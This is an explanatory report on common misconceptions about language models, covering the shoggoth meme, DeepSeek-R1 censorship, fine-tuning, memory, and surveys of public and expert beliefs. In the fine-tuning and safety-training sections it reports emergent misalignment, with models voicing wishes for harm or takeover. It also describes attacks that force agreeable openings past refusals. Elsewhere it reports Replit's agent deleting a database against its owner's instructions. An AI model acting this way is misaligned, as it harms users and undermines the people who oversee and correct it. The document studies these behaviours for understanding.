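A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in a story by H. P. Lovecraft, one of a race of artificial servants that rebelled against their creators. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest drew two of them. The first, labeled "GPT-3", was the bare creature. The second, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF" (for reinforcement learning from human feedback), held up a small smiley-face mask. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces how the joke turned into a training diagram. By February 2023 another user had redrawn it so that the creature represented pretraining, a human face represented training on examples,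 and the smiley represented RLHF. Elon Musk posted a version that month, and it got 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth With Smiley Face*.

People have meant different things by the picture. The novelist Bruce Sterling, quoted in *Folk stories are never facts* (2023), took the mask to be "the public interface, the web page, the prompt", none of which is part of the model. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes an essay he wrote with Henry Farrell that calls models shoggoths because they condense the chaos of human writing, which makes them more like library catalogs than individual minds.

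Berg and Rosenblatt (2025) made a much more literal version of the claim in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, published in The Wall Street Journal in June 2025. They wrote that pretraining produces an alien intelligence and that developers then "paint a friendly face on it". They said their experiment showed "how easily that face paint comes off".

The picture is right that pretraining comes first, uses far more text, and leaves a model able to write in many voices, some of them vile. Post-training makes one voice the default. But a mask is a separate object from the face behind it, and post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. In symbols,

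θ_assistant = θ_base + Δ

where Δ is the list of changes that post-training made to the weights. Anyone who has both sets of weights can subtract Δ and recover the base model. However, Δ also contains what the model learned about following instructions, answering questions and reasoning at length. Subtracting it leaves a program that continues documents, not a franker assistant.

The base model isn't neutral either, because its training text has its own slants and gaps. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. A model with no political post-training could still repeat what a government's newspapers had published online.

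### DeepSeek-R1's two layers of censorship

When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, users noticed that it avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 model, and many people assumed the downloaded copy would be uncensored. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) stated that censorship "appears not to be present when the model is run locally". A TechCrunch article, reposted as Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, disputed this, citing a Wired investigation that found censorship in both the app and the model.

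Part of the confusion may come from people running different models. The full R1 is too big for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released small Qwen and Llama models trained on its outputs. Fortune (2025) tried one with 8 billion weights on a MacBook. It answered questions about Tiananmen Square and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It didn't answer when asked whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, but it did answer the same question about Donald Trump.

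Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied R1 itself. They first looked at an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of those too, and many asked for something harmful. So they gathered new prompts, discarded any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept those that triggered censorship in R1. This left about 10,030 prompts in English. R1 skipped its usual reasoning on all of them. In 97.3% of cases it produced a stock passage favorable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. In the other 2.7% it refused outright.

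The same behavior appears when people run R1 on their own machines, so DeepSeek's servers can't be its only source. The collection doesn't show how often R1 censors political answers in general, because the team kept only the prompts that triggered censorship.

R1's answers can also omit facts that it has just written in its reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its answers on 99 frequently censored topics, and on nearly all of them the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords. The reasoning is often longer than the answer, which may explain part of the gap, but the model evidently still had the information.

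DeepSeek's chat service adds separate filters. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 sensitive questions, each in English and two forms of written Chinese, to five Chinese services in March 2025 and intercepted the traffic between server and browser. DeepSeek's service, which they tested with its V3 model rather than R1, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once in five tries.

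Sometimes the service blocked a question before the model wrote anything. More often the server began to send an answer, then stopped with an error code for filtered content, and an error message replaced any text already on the screen. This happened with "Who is the leader of China?", because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. The service blocked the same questions in all five tries, but it blocked answers much less consistently, presumably because sampling produced different answers.

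An answer that appears and then vanishes is therefore a sign of separate software, but a plain refusal can come from either that software or the model itself. With a closed model, outsiders usually can't tell which. Lin concludes that censorship is a substantial but partly editable part of what R1 learned, and notes that independent groups have produced versions that refuse less. The filter picture is right to the extent that some learned behavior can change without destroying the rest.

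### What fine-tuning exposes

Berg and Rosenblatt's experiment used fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a narrow set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Berg and Rosenblatt repeated the experiment with GPT-4o for $10, then asked the fine-tuned model more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it preferred for various groups. Some answers expressed a wish for the eradication of Jews or of white people, whereas the original model's answers were all benign. Hostile answers were a small minority for several groups, at 10% for Arabs, 7% for Muslims and under 5% for Christians, Buddhists, Hispanics and black people.

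The effects of fine-tuning depend on the training examples, whereas simply removing a mask should expose much the same thing whatever the examples were. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two cases. In one, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s, which is no reason to think that the real model is a nineteenth-century person. In the other, researchers trained on the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

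Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters, and that each later training example is evidence about which character the assistant is. In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule:

new odds of a malicious character = old odds × P(code | malicious) / P(code | helpful)

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 99, and a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to put a security hole in code unasked. After an unrequested hole appears, the odds become 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. If the user asked for the hole, both are about equally likely to write it, so the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues consider this strict form somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it explains why the same code can have such different effects.

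Evidence from inside GPT-4o supports this. Researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after this kind of fine-tuning. Strengthening the feature increased the misbehavior, and weakening it reduced the misbehavior. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. So Berg and Rosenblatt are right that the ugly material comes from pretraining and that it is worrying how little training can bring it out. But the toxic persona is one of many characters the model can write. Their own results on white people ranged from anti-white hatred to white-supremacist fantasies, and a single hidden mind would be unlikely to hold both views.

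In March 2023, the blogger Robert_AIZI questioned the idea of a single hidden mind in *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, and suggested that there might be nothing beneath the masks but more masks. The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. Marks and colleagues leave the question open. The possibilities they describe range from a network that has alien aims and plays the assistant to further them, to one that has no aims and runs the assistant as an operating system runs a program.

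They think current observations do little to decide between these views. Reusing a character learned in pretraining is an easy way for a network to do well in post-training, which favors the second view. But reinforcement learning has also produced strong game players from random weights, with no characters to draw on. Much longer post-training might therefore create aims that belong to no character. A hidden agent is a serious hypothesis, but training a model to be polite does not imply that it has one.

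### How far safety training reaches

Safety training can be shallow without hiding a separate model behind it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that it changes a model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of a response. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure" the other 1%, and goes on to comply in 90% of the replies that open with "Sure". It then complies with 0.9% of harmful requests, but with 90% if something forces the reply to open with "Sure". Some attacks have worked this way, using near-gibberish strings that researchers optimized to make the reply begin agreeably.

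"Shallow" here refers to position in the text. The whole network computes the probabilities for the first token, as it does for every other token, so the finding doesn't show that safety is a separate part that could be removed.

Not all refusals depend on the opening. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, without the chat format, the start of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon, including the first step. The model always changed the subject. They also had it continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task it tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had changed what the model wrote even in the user's turn. But when they gave Claude Opus 4.6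 a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it continued with what looked like part of a code file, as a base model might.

The evidence on how well good behavior carries over to new situations is just as uneven. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. An earlier report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026), was more encouraging. It found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but did not improve behavior in separate audits.

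Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the faults in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for. All ten faults already had public tests, so the results are less informative about faults that nobody has learned to measure. Together, these results suggest that how deeply safety training changes a model varies, and depends a lot on whether the examples teach a general habit or the answers to one kind of question.

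### What a conversation changes

Berg and Rosenblatt fine-tuned their own copy of the model, but Al-Sibai's Futurism report on the experiment, *This Machine Hates*, attributed the result to "some tricky prompting". Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation with that copy, though other people's ChatGPT was unaffected. Prompting, which includes an ordinary chat of any length, changes only what the model reads, and its effect ends when the text leaves the context.

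A chat doesn't change the model's weights, though it can look like training. A user who corrects the spelling of a name will see the right spelling for the rest of the chat, and researchers call this in-context learning. A very large number of users usually share the same weights, so if each chat changed them, one person's corrections or lies would affect the answers strangers get.

Suppose a user mentions a penicillin allergy while asking about a sore throat. If the user asks about antibiotics later in the same chat, the model can take the allergy into account because the earlier message is still in the context. It can't do this in a new chat that starts with an empty context.

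But the product's software might save a note that the user is allergic to penicillin and insert it into the context of later chats. The model then seems to remember the allergy, although it processes the note as new input in each chat. The company may also keep a log of the original chat, which the model has no access to unless software retrieves it. Deleting the note does not necessarily delete the log.

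The allergy can reach the weights only if the company later puts that log into the training data for a new version of the model. Even then, the new model probably couldn't repeat it, because the sentence occurred only once among trillions of tokens. But it is still possible, and a fact in the weights is much harder to remove than a note or a log.

Whether a company trains on its users' chats depends on its terms and settings, not on how language models work. Terms can differ between a company's consumer app and its business service, and they can change. Lin recommends asking where a product stores information, who can access it in each place, how long the company keeps it, and whether the company reuses it for training. Asking the chatbot is a poor substitute because it may not have access to the current policy or the user's settings.

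The belief that a model keeps nothing from a chat is the more dangerous one for privacy. Engineers call models "stateless", but they mean only that ordinary use doesn't change the weights. A doctor who takes the word to mean that nothing is stored, and pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot, may leave a copy in the company's logs. Many privacy rulings have to deal with such copies more than with the weights. The opposite belief, that a model learns from its chats, also does harm. A manager who spends an afternoon explaining the firm's rules to a chatbot, and assumes it has learned them, may find that a new chat the next morning contains none of them.

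## What surveys show about who believes what

Surveys have asked the American public how chatbots work and have asked AI researchers whether models understand language or count as intelligent. Nobody seems to have surveyed journalists, legislators, officials or judges in the same way, although other people rely on what they write and decide.

### The American public

The most direct evidence comes from an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research. They weighted the sample to represent the adult population and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their analysis focused on attitudes to AI, but they released the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to examine what people understood about AI.

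Most people surveyed (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew what a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt. The last column below gives a rough estimate of what people believed, after correcting for guessing.

| Answer | Share choosing it | Estimate without guessers |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | 39% |
| It guesses what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | 22% |
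| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | 15% |
| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% | 0% |

The four shares add up to 100%, so the poll apparently didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, and people with no idea had to pick something. Blind guessing would give each answer 25%, which is within the margin of error of the 28% who chose the answer the poll counted as correct. But not everyone was guessing, because only 6% chose the hidden human writer. If all of that 6% were guessing, and guessers spread themselves evenly over the four answers, then 24% of respondents guessed. The last column therefore subtracts 6 points from each answer. The true shares could be lower still, because guessers may have ruled out the human writer as absurd and chosen among the other three. Even so, the database answer is well ahead of the others.

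Regular users did no better. Among them, 27% chose the guessing answer and 44% the database.

The answer counted as correct is close to Harper's sentence in The Atlantic about "statistically informed guesses", which many specialists consider misleading because it describes sampling but not the computation inside the model. Someone who knew about reinforcement learning and planned rhymes would still have chosen that answer, because the other three are worse, and so would someone who thinks a chatbot is no more than a phone's autocomplete. The poll therefore can't separate the people in the 28% who hold the deflationary misconception from those who understand the subject. The database answer isn't always entirely wrong either, since many chatbots search the web before they write.

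Respondents also answered a question about how AI systems learn to write. The answer scored as correct, that they read huge amounts of text, was chosen by 39%. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for writing, which is wrong. Another 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. This was also scored as wrong, but it resembles the part of post-training in which people write example responses. College graduates and frequent users did better, and older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules.

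Mishra worries that people who picture a database will trust chatbots too much. In a further question, 51% correctly said what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, but the question tests whether people know a piece of jargon. In October 2025 Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 American adults about the idea itself. Only 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, yet 74.4% agreed that an AI's definitive answer might still be wrong, and 67.6% rejected the statement that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up.

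If both samples represent American adults, at least 19% of adults must both choose the database answer and expect possible errors, since 45% chose the database and 74.4% expected possible errors. They may reason that databases contain mistakes too. The database view could still lead people to trust chatbots more than they should, but a survey would have to measure that view and trust in the same people to test this.

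Eom and colleagues also found that 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Respondents had been told earlier in the survey that some AI technologies can work without human supervision. The statement is true if it means only that somebody has to start the program, but false if it means that models always follow instructions. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database against its owner's instructions. In the same set of questions, 65.3% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. At least some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are hard to reconcile unless "responsible" refers to the company.

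People can know the vocabulary of AI, or hear a lot about it, without understanding it. In April 2026 YouGov found that 34% of Americans could say what "LLM" stands for, while 48% said they weren't sure. Even among people who use AI daily, only 41% could say. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 48% had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Someone who thinks first of *The Terminator* may still know that ChatGPT is nothing like it, so these answers show what people associate with AI rather than what they believe about it.

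Researchers have less often studied beliefs that attribute too much to language models. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from a point of view of one's own. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had it was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. The averages were much higher, at about 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group thought it quite likely.

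The two groups differed more about which abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. No ability on the list got that answer from a majority of the researchers. This belief can lead people to mistaken conclusions. They may decide that a chatbot has feelings because its novel impressed them, or that it can't really write a novel because they are sure it has no feelings.

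### Researchers who study language

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for handling human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and drew 480 responses. The results use only the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that criterion.

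The paper's abstract reports an almost even split on "whether language models understand language". Respondents saw a much more hypothetical statement, that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". A researcher could agree with this while thinking that no model in 2022 understood anything. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. When the statement also allowed the model to train on images and other data, 67% agreed.

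The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the word as they thought the field should. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means, as in the dispute over functionalism described earlier. The even split also partly reflects who answered. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. Weighting Americans at 35% would lower overall agreement to roughly 46%.

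The survey also asked researchers to predict how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. On average, they predicted that 49% would agree that a text-only model could understand language, which was almost exactly right. This is weak evidence that they knew their colleagues' views, because they chose from five ranges, such as 40–60%, and blind guesses would also average about 50%.

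Respondents were furthest off when predicting their colleagues' views on scaling. They expected 47% to agree that existing techniques, given the data and computing power that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but 17% did. They also underestimated, by 19 points, how many colleagues thought that most published work in the field was of dubious scientific value. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

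An outsider who asks one NLP researcher what others in the field think may get a sincere but very inaccurate answer. Researchers can also misjudge their own subject. Half of the respondents expected some important problems to require explicit representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory. The chatbots that have since taken over much of the field's work have no such representations built in, though the prediction is hard to refute because it was only about "some" problems.

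*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey completed by 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, in fields including NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science. Respondents were recruited through mailing lists and social media, so people with a particular interest in the question were probably more likely to answer. Overall, 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent. About half of the postdocs and students agreed, compared with 23% of senior researchers.

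The survey also listed possible components of intelligence and asked which ones current systems lacked. Of the respondents, 59% ticked reasoning, 58% ticked planning and only 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that opinion has moved since the even split of 2022. The comparison is weak, because the 2022 survey asked about a possible future model and this one asked about existing models. Leaving a box empty also doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent thinks models have the ability. For example, 47% left the box for embodiment empty, though ChatGPT has no body, and 37% left the box for consciousness empty.

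Both surveys of researchers mostly record how the respondents use contested words. Neither included questions about the errors described in this report, such as the belief that a model trained on reward must want reward, or that a chain of thought is a search. Whether a researcher considers ChatGPT intelligent doesn't show how well they understand how it works.

### Experts on AI risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to link experts' knowledge to their fears about AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship program that Field also belonged to. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so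 those results apparently include only seven of them.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of them matter most for Field's argument.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
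| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the others, a view Field calls "AI as a controllable tool". People who agreed with one of the last two also tended to agree with the other, a view Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These correlations between statements don't divide the experts into two camps. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The three professions also gave similar answers on whether drives for self-preservation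 will emerge, but they disagreed much more about whether anyone could switch the system off.

Four of the five statements are forecasts or judgments about future systems, and the fifth is about what researchers should worry about, so none is a misconception about how present models work. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, the experts contradicted each other. One named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", and another named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans.

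The survey's best-known figure is wrong as stated. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. But the experts rated their familiarity on a five-step scale (never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, know it well), and the body of the paper gives 21% as the share in the top two steps. A table puts 63% in the bottom two, which leaves 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, as had an unknown number of the other 63%.

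Even the correct figure is weak evidence of what these experts understand. By the same measure, 43% of them were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard idea from machine learning theory, but that doesn't mean they can't train a model. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Of these experts, 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence and 51% expected drives for self-preservation, one of the theory's main predictions, so at least 14% expected these drives without knowing the term.

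Field suspects that skepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The survey offers some support for this. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 25 people. Safety researchers also know the term because they already take the risk seriously, so their concern could just as easily have led them to the literature as come from reading it.

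An experiment in the same survey offers a better test of cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts, then had them rate the statements again. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the control, was a *Wired* article on blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading one short text also teaches people much less than knowing the literature would. Still, if people were skeptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading one might have had a clearer effect.

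### Journalists, legislators, officials and judges

The available evidence on lawmakers covers their interest in AI, their use of it and their opinion of their own knowledge. In April 2023, Fox News asked members of Congress to grade their understanding of AI out of ten (Raasch, 2023). Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself about 1.5, and Representative Nancy Mace "eight or nine". Nobody checked the grades, and a lower one may not mean less knowledge.

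Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered an anonymous six-question poll on AI use and policy in March 2026, and that most of them used AI in their legislative work. If lawmakers resemble the regular users in the Searchlight poll, they won't have learned from using AI how a chatbot produces an answer.

LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers observed how state legislators behaved instead of surveying them. They emailed the legislators either expert information or stories about AI. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage with either kind of email. This is useful to anyone who wants to inform legislators, but opening an email doesn't show what they already believed.

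No known survey has tested whether legislators or their staff think that a chatbot looks up its answers, learns from each conversation, or can report why it did something. Commentators often assume that lawmakers know too little. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills introduced across 48 states in 2026 and argues for more independent expertise inside Congress, so that members depend less on industry briefings. The case for better advice is reasonable however much lawmakers already know.

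No known survey of this kind covers journalists or judges, and the results for the public are a poor guide to them. Most judges and journalists have degrees, and graduates did better on how AI learns, but surveys of researchers show that even specialists disagree about what to call the result. In the news stories about Grok and Replit, some reporters treated a chatbot's account of itself as evidence. We can't estimate from these stories what share of reporters would do the same, because the stories that attract criticism are the ones that got it wrong.

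## Where the errors come from and how they spread

Surveys can show how many people think of a chatbot as a database, but not where they got the idea. Comparing the seven cases suggests some sources that several of them share.

| Claim | True starting point | Faulty step | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only predicts the next word | Pretraining scores next-token predictions, and text comes out one token at a time | Treats the format of the output as a description of the computation | Deflationary |
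| Its goal is a low loss or a high reward | Training changes the weights to lower the loss or raise the reward | Assumes the trained model wants what the training program optimizes | Inflationary |
| It looks up or copies stored text | Models can reproduce some passages word for word, and some products search documents | Generalizes from those cases to all output | Deflationary |
| It searches through possible answers | Some products compare many attempts, and a chain of thought can backtrack | Assumes that any single answer has already beaten its rivals | Inflationary |
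| Errors must multiply and output must be average | Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and pretraining fits the frequencies in human text | Assumes that nothing repairs errors and that a model can only imitate | Deflationary |
| It can tell us why it gave an answer | Some of what a model writes about itself depends on its internal state | Treats a plausible explanation as a record of the cause | Inflationary |
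| Safety training is a filter, and chats retrain the model | Some products add filters and save notes between chats | Confuses the weights with the software around them | Both |

People who make the first two claims start from the same kind of fact, the formula used in training, and draw opposite and mistaken conclusions. A skeptic infers that the system is too simple to understand anything, while someone worried about AI infers that it has a goal. A person's attitude toward AI may affect which mistake they make, but it doesn't explain why both of them misinterpret the formula.

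### Slogans and outdated descriptions

Lin traces several of the errors to phrases that people have detached from their original purpose. "Bullshit generators", for example, relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to the truth. In that sense, the phrase is a fair comment on the pretraining loss, which has no term for truth. Without that definition, the phrase suggests that most of what chatbots write is false. "Stochastic parrots" and the "blurry JPEG" lost their context in much the same way.

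Lin's history of the deflationary claims is plausible, though Lin supports it with examples and doesn't measure how the phrases spread. It explains less about the inflationary claims. The idea that a model wants reward comes more from textbook definitions than from any slogan, and people ask a chatbot why it deleted a database without a slogan prompting them to.

Many people may rarely come across the slogans or any better explanation of how language models work. For *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify items that explained how these models generate text. The share was 31% on YouTube and under 3% in every other channel. YouTube's share may be higher partly because its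 transcripts were longer, averaging about 5,450 words, compared with about 1,160 for news articles.

The definition of an explanation was broad enough to include mentions of a model's probabilistic nature and of limitations such as having "no real understanding of content". Harper's sentence about statistically informed guesses would probably have counted, so even misleading explanations like that one were rare in this material. Readers had to form their own picture of how a chatbot works, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that people borrow it from older technologies, which would fit the popularity of the database answer in the Searchlight poll. Health coverage may not be typical, though, and slogans are probably more common in opinion columns about AI itself.

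Other errors were once reasonable descriptions of language models. In 2020, GPT-3 was a base model that continued documents and did badly at long sums. Post-training, web search and long chains of thought came later, and many people never updated what they had learned. In The Argument, Piper suggests that people take AI more seriously when their daily work gives them a reason to use it. In Piper's account, journalists and sociologists are mostly scornful, while economists, analysts and programmers have seen AI do things they knew to be hard.

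That is Piper's impression rather than a survey result, and it is about what people think AI can do. Using AI doesn't seem to correct beliefs about how it works, since regular users in the Searchlight poll chose the database answer about as often as everyone else. A correct answer looks the same whether the system calculated it or looked it up.

Old descriptions can also make models seem less goal-directed than they are. The argument about reward that Turner later withdrew, for example, suited a robot trained from scratch but not a pretrained language model. People who keep up with the news can pick up misconceptions too. Speculation about OpenAI's newest models spread the claim about search, in some cases before anyone outside the company could use those models.

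### Technical terms with everyday meanings

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned colleagues against "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may mislead himself and others about what it does. He recommended calling the procedure something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood.

McDermott's test of renaming a term works well on "reward". If reward were called "the multiplier", which is all it is in the training formula, few people would assume that a trained model wants a high multiplier. The new name would make clear that the claim needs evidence, though it would not settle whether some models do pursue high scores. "Memory" causes a different problem, because it can mean the weights, the context or a product's saved notes. Someone who learns that a chatbot "has memory" may conclude that its weights change during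 a chat.

Turner found a similar problem with "loss" and in 2022 distinguished four uses of the word. It can mean a mathematical function or the number a computer calculates. People also describe a loss function as "representing" its designers' goal and an agent as "caring about" low loss. An argument can start with the mathematical function and end with an agent's desires without anyone noticing that the meaning has changed.

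LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that such ambiguity is often useful to the people who create it. Polysemy means that a word has several related meanings. They coin the term "glosslighting" for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning, while remaining free to fall back on the technical one. One of their examples is the paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that popularized chain-of-thought prompting. The paper leaves open whether the network is actually "reasoning", but its title is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Another example is "agent", which can mean any program that maps inputs to outputs, but Google's public description of AI agents mentions reasoning, planning, memory and some autonomy.

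LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic if its misleading effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. With this definition they don't have to guess at motives, but the charge is hard to refute because almost any familiar word in a successful field could qualify. They argue from selected examples and don't count how often researchers retreat to the narrow definition when challenged.

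Statistical alternatives to human terms can also mislead. Some critics object to "hallucination" because models have no perception, and explain that a model that invents a citation is producing a statistically likely sequence. But a correct citation is also a statistically likely sequence, so this doesn't explain the error. Anthropic found a more specific explanation for at least some errors: a familiar name can wrongly switch off Claude's default of declining to answer. Replacing a human term with a statistical one can bring back the claim that a model only predicts the next word.

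Glessmer (2026) summarizes rewordings proposed by Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender. They would replace "the model consumes data" with a statement that the data is used to set the model's weights, which is more accurate and less biological. They would also change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", which makes it clear who is responsible. The same pattern works badly for agents, because "Lemkin used Replit's agent" omits that the software deleted his database against his instructions.

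### Highbrow misinformation

Piper calls the next-word claim "highbrow misinformation", a term the philosopher Joseph Heath introduced in 2025 for certain claims about climate change that are seldom technically false but give educated readers the wrong idea. The accurate version is often deep in the text, in a context that leads most people to misread it.

The next-word claim fits this description well. It is true of the output, respected publications print it, and a writer can easily find experts who endorse it. Harper's article fits less clearly, because Piper also considers several of its statements false, which would make them ordinary misinformation.

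Heath's pattern also appears in research on beliefs about AI. The abstracts of Field's survey and the 2022 survey of language researchers each misdescribe a result that the paper itself states correctly, so anyone who reads only the abstract is misinformed. This can happen without anyone trying to reassure or alarm readers, because an abstract has to be short and qualifications take up space.

The label describes how a text is written, not its effect on readers. No known study has tested whether people who read articles like Harper's know less about language models than people who don't. Applying the label also requires an agreed account of the facts, and Piper's own claim that almost all of a model's intelligent behavior comes from post-training is disputed.

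### Human-like wording in research and the news

Studies of large collections of text give better evidence on how common human-like descriptions are. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, developed an automatic measure. They take a sentence about a piece of technology, hide the words that name it, and have an older language model called RoBERTa estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

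A = log(P("he", "she" and other human pronouns) / P("it" and other nonhuman pronouns))

A score of 0 means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. The average in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, which corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1 in favor of a nonhuman pronoun.

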